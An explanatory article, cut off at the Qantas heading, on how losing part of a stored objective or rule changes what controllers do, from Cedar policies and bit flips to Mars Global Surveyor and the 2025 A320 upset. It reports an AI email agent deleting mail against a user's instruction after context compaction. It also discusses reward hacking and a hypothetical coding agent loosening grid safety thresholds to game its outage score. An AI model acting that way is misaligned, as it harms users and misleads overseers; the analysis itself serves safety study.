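# Partial corruption of stored objectives and rules in AI controllers

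## What a stored objective is and what partial corruption means

In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, asked an AI agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and to take no action until she told it to. The agent began deleting emails anyway. By her account, which Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, the software had replaced the agent's long working record with a shorter version that left out her instruction to wait.

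Partial corruption is an unintended change to part of a stored objective while the rest stays intact and usable. The agent in Yue's inbox still had a task and the means to carry it out, but it had lost a restriction. The same kind of damage can occur in a table of flight parameters or in a neural network. The causes range from a cosmic ray that alters data in a memory chip to a summary that leaves out a sentence.

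### Controllers, objectives and clauses

A controller is the part of a system that chooses actions. The term comes from control engineering, and the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to the hazard analysis method System-Theoretic Process Analysis, gives the usual description. A controller sends commands to a process and receives feedback from it. It contains a control algorithm, which determines which command to send, and a process model, which holds the controller's current beliefs about the process. One of the handbook's examples is an airliner's brake unit, which engages the brakes automatically on landing. Its process model has to include whether the aircraft has landed, and switches that register weight on the wheels can supply that information. The description also fits people, with operating procedures in place of the algorithm. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches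 to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies the method to frontier AI systems. Flight software, a trained network and a language-model agent are all controllers in this sense.

A stored objective is the goal, reward, rule set or instructions that a controller acts on, in whatever form they are stored. It belongs with the control algorithm, not the process model. Leveson and Thomas mention a controller whose process model has a car in Park when it is in Reverse. That controller can cause an accident even though all its rules are intact.

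A qualifying clause is a condition, exception or limit that narrows when a rule permits an action. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study a closely related idea, the "side constraint", which is a user's requirement that changes which actions are acceptable but can be removed without changing the task's goal. In their example, a user asks an assistant to email Sarah about a late arrival and adds that from now on it must show every draft before sending. Without the second request, the goal is still to email Sarah. Side constraints also include matters of taste and formatting, which qualifying clauses do not, and they cover only what users tell language models, whereas a qualifying clause can be in any kind of store.

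A rule for an agent that tidies a mail archive makes a convenient example:

> delete a message if it is over a year old AND the owner has approved AND it is not under legal hold

A legal hold is an order to preserve records that a lawsuit or investigation may need. Without the approval clause, the rule deletes old messages that no legal hold covers, which could pass for an ordinary retention policy. Without the hold clause, it deletes old messages with the owner's consent. Without the age clause, it deletes any message the owner has approved for deletion and no hold covers. Neither of these last two versions would look broken to a reader.

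### Four forms of storage

**Explicit rules** are statements in a formal language that a program evaluates one by one. Cedar, a language for deciding who may do what in a piece of software, is typical. A Cedar policy has an effect (permit or forbid) and a scope, which covers who is asking, for which action and on which resource. It may also have conditions, in clauses that begin with "when" or "unless". AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* contains a policy that controls an AI agent's use of a refund tool and permits a refund when the user is John and the amount is under $500. Cedar requires a semicolon at the end of a policy, but conditions are optional, so the same policy without its test of the amount is still valid and lets John refund any sum. Similarly, if the scope mentions the requester without narrowing who that is, the policy applies to everyone.

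**Numerical parameters** hold an objective as settings that fixed software reads. On DeltaQuad drones, one number sets the radius of the geofence, an invisible boundary around the home position, and another sets its height. A 0 for either switches that limit off. ArduPilot's *Complete Parameter List*, the reference for a widely used autopilot program, includes a setting for what a ground vehicle does after a crash: 0 makes it do nothing, 1 makes it hold its position, and 2 makes it hold and disarm. Because 1 and 0 differ by one binary digit, a single bit flip (a stored 0 becoming 1, or the reverse) is enough to remove the crash response, and it leaves a value that an operator might have chosen on purpose. The archive rule would need a number for the age limit, say 365 days. If the highest bit of that number flips, it becomes 109, and the agent treats messages less than four months old as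 if they were over a year old.

**Network weights** are the learned numbers that determine what a neural network does. Developers can put rules into them by training. Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Deliberative Alignment*, trained OpenAI's o-series models to recall a set of safety specifications and reason over them before answering. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes those specifications as human-written and interpretable, which is true of the written text. The version that a model recalls is stored in its weights. There, a clause has no separate location and shares its numbers with everything else the model has learned, so nobody can find a missing exception by reading the weights.

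**Text in a language model's context** is the most recent form and the least protected. The context is everything the model reads before its next step: standing instructions, the conversation so far, and tool results. An agent harness, the software that runs the model's tools and manages its memory, assembles this text. Because a model can take in only a limited amount, the harness eventually has to shorten the history, a process called compaction. In the usual procedure, as Wang and colleagues describe it, the harness waits until the history reaches a set fraction of the limit, has a model summarise it, and replaces the history with the summary. After that, an instruction the user gave in the replaced conversation affects the model only if the summary repeats it.

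One system can keep its objective in several of these forms. An agent that applies the refund policy has trained weights, instructions in its context and a Cedar rule outside the model. Damage to one of them leaves the others unchanged, so the agent may keep requesting a refund that the Cedar rule blocks, or the Cedar rule may allow a refund that only the lost instruction would have prevented.

### From fault to failure

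Engineers who work on dependable computing use separate terms for the stages by which damage becomes harm. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines three. A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and the state includes stored information. A *fault* is the known or presumed cause of an error. Laprie's later slides, *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, name the links between these stages. Activation turns a fault into an error, propagation carries the error to the point of failure, and causation makes the failure of one component a fault for the next.

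Suppose a faulty summarising step drops the legal-hold clause from the archive rule. That step is the fault, and the shortened rule now in the context is the error. The error has no effect outside the agent as long as the agent meets only messages that no hold covers. The failure occurs when the agent deletes an old message whose owner has approved deletion but which a court case needs. For the lawyers who later search the archive, the missing message is a fault in their own system, where it can cause another error and failure.

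An error can exist long before it causes a failure, and some errors never cause one. Avižienis and colleagues give two reasons. Redundancy elsewhere in the system may stop the error, or the system may never use the damaged part of its state or may overwrite it first. An experiment by Wang and colleagues gives a rough idea of how often errors cause no failure. They gave an agent an inbox to review, told it not to act until instructed, and let compaction take place partway through each of 100 sessions. The instruction survived in 25 of the summaries. The agent deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction. The other 47 sessions with a dropped instruction ran on a damaged objective but ended with no email deleted, so a check of the results alone would have missed the damage.

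An error of this sort is *latent*, meaning that it is present but no person or monitoring program has detected it. A fault that has not yet produced any error is *dormant*. A *silent* fault changes results without an error message, a crash or any other alarm. An error can stay latent even while it is doing harm, usually because the fault behind it is silent. When hardware silently stores or computes a wrong value, engineers call this silent data corruption, or SDC.

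Two terms from Avižienis and colleagues are easy to misread here. They use "silent failure" for a system that delivers no service at all, which users tend to notice quickly. A silent fault leads instead to what they call "unsignaled failure", meaning harm without a warning. They use "partial failure" for a system that has lost some of its functions and continues with the rest. A controller that has lost a qualifying clause from a permission usually keeps all its functions and can also do some things it should not.

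Partial corruption damages *integrity*, which the same authors define as the absence of improper alterations to a system. They count blocking a correct update as an improper alteration, so an archive agent that never receives a newly approved exception also has an integrity problem, even though its old rule is unchanged.

### Conditions that resemble partial corruption

Total loss is the easiest to tell apart from partial corruption, at least where the designers chose a safe default. With an empty set of policies, Cedar denies every request because no policy permits anything. Refunds stop, and somebody investigates after John complains. If only the amount test is lost, John doesn't complain. Not every store has a safe default, however. Zeros in both of DeltaQuad's geofence settings would remove the whole fence and leave the aircraft able to fly, although a fault that wiped every parameter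 on board would presumably keep it on the ground.

An objective can also be wrong from the start. Avižienis and colleagues call this a specification fault when the description of what the system should do is inadequate because of an omission, a mistaken assumption or a typing error. The system then does something its users cannot accept, even though it complies with its specification. A mistake in turning the requirement into a stored rule has a similar effect, as in AWS's refund example. The written requirement allows refunds of "$500 or less", but the policy tests whether the amount is less than 500, so a refund of exactly $500 meets the requirement and fails the rule. Every copy of the policy has this flaw, including the one its developers approved, so the flaw is not a result of corruption.

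In practice, a stored objective is corrupted when it differs from the version that someone with the authority to do so approved. Engineers can look for corruption by comparing the store with a reference copy, which is a protected copy of the approved version. This comparison can't find a mistake in the approved version itself. Whether an error counts as corruption can therefore depend on whether it was approved. Avižienis and colleagues list configuration faults, in which somebody enters a wrong parameter during maintenance. If the approved age limit is 365 days and a technician types 36 by accident, the stored rule is partially corrupted. If a reviewer then approves the 36, the mistake becomes part of the objective and no longer counts as corruption.

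Disobedience is harder to separate from loss, because the behaviour can look identical. A controller may break a rule that is still intact in its store. Leveson and Thomas give analysts a general warning that a line in a diagram from a controller to the thing it controls shows only that the controller can send commands, not that they will be followed. The inbox experiment shows both loss and disobedience. In 2 of the 30 sessions with unauthorised deletions, the summary had kept the user's instruction and the agent deleted emails anyway. The researchers then reran the sessions from the same summaries, but restated the instruction in the user's first message after compaction. Sessions with unauthorised deletions fell from 30 in 100 to 13. Lost text therefore accounts for a good part of the problem, but the agent sometimes broke the rule even when it had the text.

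An investigator can settle the question for explicit rules, parameters and context by reading the store, but not for weights. Comparing the weights with a reference copy shows whether any have changed. If none have, the behaviour came from training, not corruption. If some have, the comparison shows which ones changed and their old values, but the investigator still has to find out by experiment whether the network has lost a rule or would have broken it anyway.

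## How losing one clause changes what a rule allows

Anyone who can read a stored rule can predict what losing each clause would do. The archive rule joins three conditions with AND, so the agent may delete a message only if the message meets all three. If one condition is lost, the agent may still delete every message it could delete before, and it may now also delete messages that failed only the lost condition. Removing a condition joined by AND can expand the set of permitted actions or leave it unchanged, but can't shrink it.

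Suppose 400 messages in the archive are over a year old. Of these, the owner has approved 50 for deletion and 40 are under legal hold, with 5 in both groups. Under the full rule, the agent deletes the 45 old messages that are approved and not under hold. Without the approval clause, it deletes all 360 old messages that are not under hold, including 315 the owner never approved for deletion. Without the hold clause, it deletes all 50 approved messages, including the 5 under hold that a court may need.

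The smaller error may well be worse. An owner is likely to notice 315 missing messages, but five extra deletions among 50 look like normal operation. A test would expose the fault only if it included one of those five messages.

Losing the approval clause also removes a human check, an effect the count doesn't capture. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder's tutorial on computer security, uses "prescript" for a rule that someone must follow before getting access to an object, which creates an opportunity for human judgment. An owner who has to approve each deletion may spot a message that belongs under legal hold but that nobody has marked.

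Clauses can overlap. The 35 messages with a hold and no approval are protected from deletion as long as either clause survives. Losing the approval clause alone causes 315 wrongful deletions and losing the hold clause alone causes 5, but losing both causes 355, because those 35 messages are then deleted too.

### Faults that loosen a rule and faults that tighten it

The effect of losing an exception depends on whether the rule permits or forbids an action. The legal-hold clause is an exception to a permission, so the agent can do more without it. If another rule forbids deleting mail from the finance department unless the message is a duplicate, losing the "unless" clause means the agent has to keep the duplicates too. Losing an alternative joined by OR also restricts the agent. If a rule lets either the owner or an administrator approve a deletion, and the words "or an administrator" vanish,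 the agent wrongly refuses deletions that only an administrator has approved.

A lost negation can do both kinds of damage at once. If "not under legal hold" becomes "under legal hold", the agent deletes the 5 approved messages it must keep and keeps the 45 it should delete.

Changing a threshold can make a rule looser or stricter. The bit flip described earlier, which turned an age limit of 365 days into 109, exposed newer messages to deletion. A flip in the next higher bit would have produced 877 and protected all messages less than about two years and five months old. The effect also depends on whether the number is a minimum or a maximum. Raising the minimum age for deletion tightens the archive rule, whereas raising the maximum refund loosens the refund policy.

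The effect of losing a whole rule depends on what the system allows by default. If an agent may do only what its rules permit, it will stop deleting mail when it loses the one rule that permits this, but it can do more if it loses a prohibition that overrides its permissions. If an agent may do anything its rules don't forbid, losing any prohibition loosens the controls on it.

For the same 1,000 messages, assuming that the agent deletes everything it may and refuses by default, the counts are:

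| Damage to the archive rule | Messages deleted | Wrongly deleted | Wrongly kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Approval clause missing | 360 | 315 | 0 |
| Hold clause missing | 50 | 5 | 0 |
| Both clauses missing | 400 | 355 | 0 |
| "Not" missing from the hold clause | 5 | 5 | 45 |
| Whole rule missing | 0 | 0 | 45 |

People tend to notice sooner when a system is too strict, because somebody is waiting for the action it refuses, as John was for his refund. Somebody who is allowed too much may never find out, or may keep quiet. Designers of access controls take advantage of this by refusing everything by default and listing what is allowed, so that an omission from the list shows up as a refusal. That precaution does little when a permission loses only one of its conditions, because the system still finds a rule that allows the action.

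An error that makes a rule too strict can take time to notice, and it can be dangerous. If an archive agent stops deleting mail, nobody may notice until the disk fills up. If an airliner's brake unit has a rule that is too strict, the brakes may not engage on landing.

### When the controller maximises a score

A rule leaves open which of the permitted actions a controller will take. Many controllers instead score each option by estimating its reward and subtracting any penalties, then take the option with the highest score. Losing a penalty can do more damage than losing a clause from a rule, because the controller searches for high scores and may find them among the options that the penalty used to discourage.

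Suppose the archive agent earns 1 point for each old message it deletes, but loses 10 points if the owner has not approved the deletion and another 10 if the message is under legal hold. Its best plan is to delete the 45 permitted messages, for a score of 45. Without the hold penalty, it deletes 50 messages and records a score of 50. The original objective scores that plan at 0, because the agent loses 50 points for deleting 5 held messages. Without the approval penalty, the agent records a score of 360 for a plan that the original objective scores at −2,790. Both recorded scores are higher than 45, so the agent's records show an improvement.

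Partial damage to a penalty may have no effect until it passes a certain point. The agent makes the same choices whether the hold penalty is 10 points or 2. If the penalty falls to half a point, deleting an approved message under hold brings a net gain, and the agent deletes all 5. (A reversed sign, which would pay the agent for the harm, is a separate fault.)

Some losses are harmless. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the kitchen's point is missing from the robot's reward, the robot may leave the kitchen dirty, but it can never raise its score by switching to a plan the owner likes less. If the bedroom's point is also missing, the robot can raise its score from 0 to 1 by cleaning only the attic instead of the other two rooms, although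 the owner would prefer the two clean rooms. Skalse and colleagues call a pair of reward functions "hackable" when such a reversal is possible. In this example, omissions are safe as long as the omitted rooms together are worth no more to the owner than any single room that remains.

The same test works for distorted numbers. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points to the owner, a robot that treats them all as worth 1 is still safe in this sense. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the robot isn't safe, because it would rather clean the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 to the owner, than the kitchen alone. The stored reward is the same in both cases, so nobody can judge the damage without knowing the correct values.

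Skalse and colleagues also prove a much more pessimistic result. If a controller can choose any policy, including one that picks actions at random with any probabilities, two reward functions can avoid being hackable only if one of them rates every policy the same. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the controller takes each action in each situation, so small changes in the probabilities can expose almost any disagreement between the two functions. The definition is very strict, though, and the researchers call it conservative. It counts any two policies that the functions rank in opposite order, even if a controller would never switch between them.

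### Omitted attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a model to analyze how bad the outcome can get when an objective leaves something out. In the model, the state of the world is a list of attributes that a person cares about, and more of any attribute is better. Each attribute has a minimum, and because they all draw on limited resources, a constraint rules out some combinations. A robot receives a proxy objective, a stand-in for the person's full preferences that includes only some of the attributes. It then changes the world gradually, within the constraint, until its proxy score approaches the highest possible value or grows without limit.

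Their first theorem is that if the robot settles in a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could get a higher score by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to raise an attribute that its objective includes, so it would not have settled there.

In the model, the designer writes the incomplete objective, but the theorem depends only on which attributes remain. It therefore applies equally to a complete objective that later loses a term.

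The paper's example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. With the complete objective, the best choice is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the objective loses the well-being term, and well-being can't go below zero, the system ends up with about 5.8 of each remaining attribute and well-being at zero. The score it maximizes rises from 15 to 17.3, while true utility falls from 20 to 17.3.

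Very little of that loss comes early. When the three remaining attributes have each risen from 5 to 5.1, the system's score has risen by 0.3 and true utility has fallen by only about 0.01. About half of the loss comes after they pass 5.7. Near the best balance, small trades between attributes barely reduce true utility, so someone watching overall results would see hardly any change at first.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell start their own version from a different position, with plenty of diversity and well-being, and give the system an objective made up of revenue and engagement quality. True utility rises at first, then levels off and falls. Every other pair of attributes they try as the objective also ends with a loss. A designer who forgets an attribute may therefore see real benefits for a while, but a system that loses a term after reaching the best balance has no such benefits left to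 gain.

In the example with the missing well-being term, the loss stops at 2.7 because well-being can't fall below zero. The second theorem gives a condition under which, for any level of utility, however low, the robot will eventually push the person below that level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Loosely, the condition is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Formally, the set of possible states with utility of at least *u* must be compact (closed and bounded) for every *u*. The condition is both necessary and sufficient for the result. It typically holds when each further gain in an attribute brings less benefit or uses up more resources than the last.

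When a system maximizes only one of two attributes, the loss in utility depends on how far the other can fall. Suppose utility is revenue plus well-being, and well-being is −*r*²/10 at a revenue of *r*. The best choice is a revenue of 5, which gives a utility of 2.5. A system that maximizes only revenue stops at a revenue of 20 and a utility of −20 if well-being can fall no lower than −40. If well-being can fall to −90, the system stops at a revenue of 30 and a utility of −60.

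### The fragility of value

In the example with four attributes, losing one term reduced total utility by about 13 per cent. Yudkowsky (2009) argued in *Value is Fragile* that some losses would destroy nearly all value. He considered a machine intelligence powerful enough to shape the whole future according to its goals. If it had almost all human values but lacked boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over, it might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. Another might value the feelings people enjoy but not the things those feelings are about, and feel that it had helped a friend without having helped anyone. A third might place no value on conscious experience and make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky said he didn't know whether this was possible.

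Yudkowsky concluded that more than one component of human value is essential in this way, though not every component. Unlike in the omitted-attributes theorem, the missing component doesn't have to compete with the others for resources. The components depend on each other, more like factors in a product than terms in a sum. If four components each stand at 5 and one drops to zero, their sum falls from 20 to 15, but their product falls from 625 to 0. The argument depends on whether human values combine like that, and the essay offers examples rather than a proof. Yudkowsky wrote that a full defence would rely on about three quarters of his earlier posts on the blog.

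He added that if the values were lost, there would be no motive left to restore them. The same is true of simpler controllers. An archive agent that has lost its hold clause has no reason to look for it unless another instruction or an outside check prompts it to.

### Conditions for serious harm

In *But exactly how complex and fragile*, Katja Grace described the traditional argument that if people get their description of a good future even slightly wrong, most futures that fit it will be worthless. She questioned this argument by asking how complex and fragile value really is. The answer must depend partly on the kind of error. Yudkowsky's examples each remove an entire component, which is a large change even if it is only one item on a list. A small error in the weight of every component could be much less harmful, or could leave the controller's choices unchanged, as the drop in the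 hold penalty from 10 points to 2 did.

These arguments also need a controller that optimises very hard. Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, defines value as fragile if small differences between two sets of values usually produce very different outcomes once something pursues each of them to an extreme. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a related mechanism, in which an objective may correlate well with success at a task until a system optimises it strongly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume a robot that always pushes its score as far as it will go.

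In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study how a controller's capability affects the risk from objectives that depend only on outcomes and stay fixed once its designer has set them. One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. If it acted at random, it would struggle to get even one change accepted. But a highly capable agent scored on the number of outages could loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, which would reduce the count but risk a catastrophic blackout. Under the paper's conditions, a safe objective for such an agent would have to contain an impractically large amount of information about what the designer wants. If that is right, a sufficiently capable agent would be dangerous even with its objective intact, and losing a clause would be a small part of the problem.

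The same paper has a more hopeful result for weaker optimisation. Even when the objective contains very little information about the designer's wishes, some objective, optimised to a limited degree, will usually give a better outcome than the starting point. Developers often limit optimisation in practice, for example by keeping a language model close to its earlier version during further training. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge gaps in their theory. The main theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, and a second version only partly relaxes this assumption. Many AI systems also run with fixed weights after training, so they do not explicitly maximise an objective while in use.

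Skalse and colleagues report that Pan and colleagues (2022) built faulty rewards for several simulated environments, and that optimising them led to reward hacking in 5 out of 9 settings. Pan and colleagues chose the faults by hand, so the figure does not estimate how often random damage would cause harm. It does show that a system can train on a wrong objective without visible harm. Skalse and colleagues also describe cases in which true reward rose along with the faulty one and then suddenly collapsed, so good early results are weak evidence that an objective is safe.

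The harm also depends on competition for resources. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, every attribute uses up some of what the others need, but real attributes don't always conflict. If an archive agent loses an instruction to write its reports in plain English, it gains nothing from writing obscure ones, so its reports may stay much the same. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the harm disappears if the robot keeps every omitted attribute at its original level, or if a person regularly updates the objective and the robot changes the world slowly enough and without waste. But a person can't rely on updates to repair a corrupted objective if the fault removes the same term each time.

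The remaining terms may also prevent some of the actions that the lost term penalized. In the archive, the approval penalty still protects the 35 unapproved messages under legal hold after the hold penalty disappears. Similarly, an agent that no longer has a penalty for deleting records might still avoid deleting them if it loses points for complaints from the legal department. The remaining penalties protect only the records they also cover, so the 5 held messages that the owner has approved would still depend on somebody complaining in time.

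A weak optimiser may barely change its behaviour after losing a term. If it considers only a few options, or stays close to what it did before, it may never reach the harmful ones. Weak optimisation is less of a safeguard when the damaged objective is a rule, because an agent that follows instructions can cause harm without searching for harmful actions. If the hold clause is missing, the agent will delete the 5 messages when it gets an ordinary request to clear out the old mail that the owner has approved.

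## Corrupted parameters in aircraft and spacecraft controllers

Damage is easiest to predict in a numerical parameter, because simple arithmetic shows what each possible bit flip would do. Suppose a controller shuts down a motor when its temperature passes 100 degrees, and stores that limit in eight binary digits, or bits. The digits stand for 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so 100 is 01100100 (64 plus 32 plus 4). Flipping the first digit would raise the limit to 228, and flipping the second instead would lower it to 36.

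How much this matters depends on the motor. Say it normally runs at 50 to 90 degrees and burns out at 120.

| Bit that flips | New limit | Effect |
|---:|---:|---|
| 128 | 228 | Motor burns out before the controller reacts |
| 64 | 36 | Motor shuts down before it has warmed up |
| 32 | 68 | Motor shuts down during normal running |
| 16 | 116 | Shutdown comes late, but in time |
| 8 | 108 | Shutdown comes late, but in time |
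| 4 | 96 | Shutdown comes slightly early |
| 2 | 102 | Almost none |
| 1 | 101 | Almost none |

Only one of the eight flips removes the protection. Two interrupt normal operation, so an operator would soon investigate. The other five leave the protection working and could go unnoticed for the life of the motor.

The storage format changes these odds. Some programs treat the first digit as a sign and would read the pattern for 228 as −28, which would stop the motor from running. If a program instead stores 100 as a 16-bit number without a sign, the eight extra digits are all zeros, and flipping any of them raises the limit by at least 256. Nine of the 16 possible flips then remove the protection.

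Human mistakes can damage parameters too, and they can replace a whole value at once.

### Mars Global Surveyor

NASA lost contact with its Mars Global Surveyor orbiter in November 2006, after ten years of operation. An internal NASA review board traced the probable cause to a bad parameter upload five months earlier. The board's preliminary report, *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), describes a chain of events that began with a harmless discrepancy.

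The spacecraft had two redundant control systems, and its operators meant to keep their parameters identical. One parameter set where the high-gain antenna, used to communicate with Earth, would point in contingency mode, a protective mode for emergencies. In September 2005 the operators updated this parameter on the two systems at different times and typed it with slightly different precision. The difference was too small to matter, but the team decided to correct it after a full memory readout revealed it.

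In June 2006 the team sent the correction to the wrong memory addresses. The upload disabled the limits on how far the solar arrays could turn. It also corrupted the antenna direction for contingency mode, the setting the team had wanted to correct. The spacecraft kept operating with both errors in its memory.

On 2 November 2006 the operators commanded the solar arrays to turn away from the Sun to control the spacecraft's temperature. With its limits disabled, one array drove against its hard stop, the physical end of its travel. The fault-protection software misclassified this as a stuck gimbal (the pivot on which the array turns) and put the spacecraft into contingency mode. The operators then received numerous alarms during a routine 13-minute contact, but the data also indicated that the array was turning freely on its backup hardware, and nothing suggested immediate danger.

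In contingency mode, the spacecraft's orientation exposed one of its two batteries directly to the Sun. The battery overheated, and the power software treated the heat as a sign of overcharging, so on each orbit it stopped charging that battery too early. The other battery could not support the full electrical load alone, and both ran down, probably within 12 hours. NASA's press release, *Report Reveals Likely Causes of Mars Spacecraft Loss*, gives an estimate of 11 hours.

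The antenna's corrupted direction setting meanwhile pointed it away from Earth, so the operators could not see that the batteries were failing. At the next scheduled contact, about two hours after the first, the main receivers detected no normal signal. The team declared an emergency on 4 November. Two other Mars orbiters began looking for the spacecraft on 14 November but did not find it, and NASA ended its recovery efforts on 28 January 2007.

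The two errors did different kinds of damage. The array limit qualified the rule that the spacecraft should turn the array as commanded, by setting a maximum angle. Losing the limit loosened that rule, but this had no visible effect until a command drove the array too far. The antenna direction was a wrong value that the spacecraft used only in contingency mode. If the antenna direction had been correct, the operators might have had several hours to notice the hot battery and respond. The routine command would not have caused an emergency if the array limits had been intact.

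The fault-protection software made things worse while working roughly as its designers intended. It applied its rule for a stuck array to an array that had hit a stop. In control-engineering terms, the damaged limit had led to an error in the process model, and the software's response to that error exposed the battery to sunlight.

The spacecraft cannot be inspected, so the explanation relies on a fault analysis by its operations contractor, Lockheed Martin, and the board calls the upload the *likely* cause. The board found that the team had followed its procedures, but that these were inadequate to catch the errors. It also concluded that periodic reviews should have checked whether the control parameters still suited the state of the spacecraft. Reading out the memory after the June upload might have been enough to catch the errors, since a similar readout had already revealed a far smaller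 discrepancy.

### The A320 event of October 2025

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230, an Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, was cruising on autopilot at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose pitched down without a command. The pitch-down lasted about 4 to 5 seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau. The aircraft lost around 100 feet, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

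The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which leads the investigation, officially lists 22 people with minor injuries, 18 passengers and four flight attendants. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes the board's records, shows no serious injuries among the 124 people on board. AirlineGeeks' *A320's Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025) gave an early count of 15 people taken to hospital, which some later accounts turned into at least 15 injured passengers. The early count and the NTSB figure may both be correct, because the early count included only people who went to hospital.

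The aircraft's elevator aileron computers, or ELACs, control the elevators, which pitch the nose up or down, and the ailerons, which roll the aircraft. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries* quotes a report to the US regulator in which JetBlue identified the second ELAC as the cause from flight-recorder data and said it had replaced it. The report also lists a pitch fault for that computer, so the malfunction does not seem to have gone entirely undetected. The BEA notice adds that the pitch-down probably happened during an ELAC switchover.

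After analysing the event, Airbus (2025) announced on 28 November that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". The same day, European and US regulators issued emergency orders requiring operators to replace or modify the affected computers, type B ELACs running software version L104, before the aircraft flew passengers again.

Airbus mentioned only "a significant number" of aircraft, but the usual figure is around 6,000, as in ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue*. In the United States, *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), the formal version of the Federal Aviation Administration's order, covered 2,007 aircraft but estimated that only about 550 might need the change. Aircraft with a suitable computer could keep flying, although many reports described a grounding of the fleet. The remedy for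 newer aircraft was mostly to undo a recent software update, which took a few hours at most, while some older ones needed new hardware.

The official documents are more cautious about the cause than Airbus was. The NTSB's record lists a concern with the design of the ELAC software as "a possible contributing factor" and describes the investigation as ongoing. Thales, which developed the computer, examined the aircraft's ELACs with NTSB investigators present, and the investigators also sent other components to their manufacturers. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued on 8 July, still describes an ELAC malfunction as only a possible contributing factor and does not mention radiation. It warns that, in the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could load the aircraft's structure beyond what it can withstand.

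The argument for radiation is by elimination. *Single Event Upset*, an analysis by the Belgian space-weather centre SIDC, reports that Airbus tested possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft components and ruled out everything except a single event upset, in which one high-energy particle flips a bit. This argument is sound only if Airbus considered every plausible cause. Neither Airbus's statement nor the regulators' directives identify the data that changed.

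The particle's origin is also disputed. *Responding to Space Weather (Solar Radiation) Vulnerability* (2025), a paper by the secretariat of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), states that solar radiation was elevated during the incident. Nautilus' *Extreme Space Weather Could Delay Your Next Flight* also links the incident to the solar activity that brought the northern lights to much of the United States in late 2025. But SIDC points out that no solar proton event was under way in late October. The powerful solar storm of that autumn began on 11 November, twelve days after the flight. SIDC therefore considers a cosmic ray more plausible.

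SIDC has the better case because it refers to a specific kind of event that did not occur, while ICAO's paper gives no measurement. However, a cosmic ray strike is hard to confirm, because cosmic rays reach cruising altitude all the time and the one that hit a particular chip would not stand out in radiation records.

Going back to the previous software version, L103+, did not change the radiation at 35,000 feet. If an upset was the trigger, L104 must therefore have tolerated it less well than L103+, whichever particle was involved. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, suspects that L104 introduced a function that the computer's other channels did not cross-check, and that it lacked enough protection for critical data. He has developed safety-critical software for nearly 45 years, but he calls this a guess. He also notes that the error-correcting memory typical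 of airliners does not cover upsets inside the processor.

Nobody has yet shown that the event involved a stored objective. The corrupted data might have been a limit or a setting, but could equally have been a sensor reading or a half-finished calculation that the computer would have overwritten a moment later. If Airbus is right, the event is good evidence that corrupted data can move an airliner's control surfaces. It is weaker evidence of what happens when a rule or limit stays damaged for months, as on Mars Global Surveyor.

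### Mariner 1 and the missing symbol

Mariner 1 was the first spacecraft NASA launched towards Venus. Its rocket veered off course on 22 July 1962, and a safety officer sent the destruct command 294.5 seconds after lift-off. NASA attributes the failure to a problem with the rocket's guidance antenna and a software error in which an equation lacked the bar over the symbol R.

According to Make Tech Easier, a consumer technology site and not a strong source, the bar stood for a smoothed average over time. Without it, the program used each raw reading. If the readings of a steady quantity were 100, 104, 97 and 99, a program that used their average, 100, would make no correction, while one that used raw values would react to an apparent jump of 4 and then a drop of 7. Omitting the bar would therefore have been much like dropping a qualifying clause that limited the program's response to deviations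 that persisted.

Accounts disagree about which symbol was missing. As Gizmodo's *The Typo That Destroyed a NASA Rocket* recounts, the *New York Times* blamed a missing hyphen in a headline five days after the launch, and the review board's explanation is often given as a "dropped hyphen or overbar". NASA now says it was not a hyphen. It is unclear whether the approved equation included the bar. If it did not, the omission was a specification fault, not corruption.

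### Qantas flight 72

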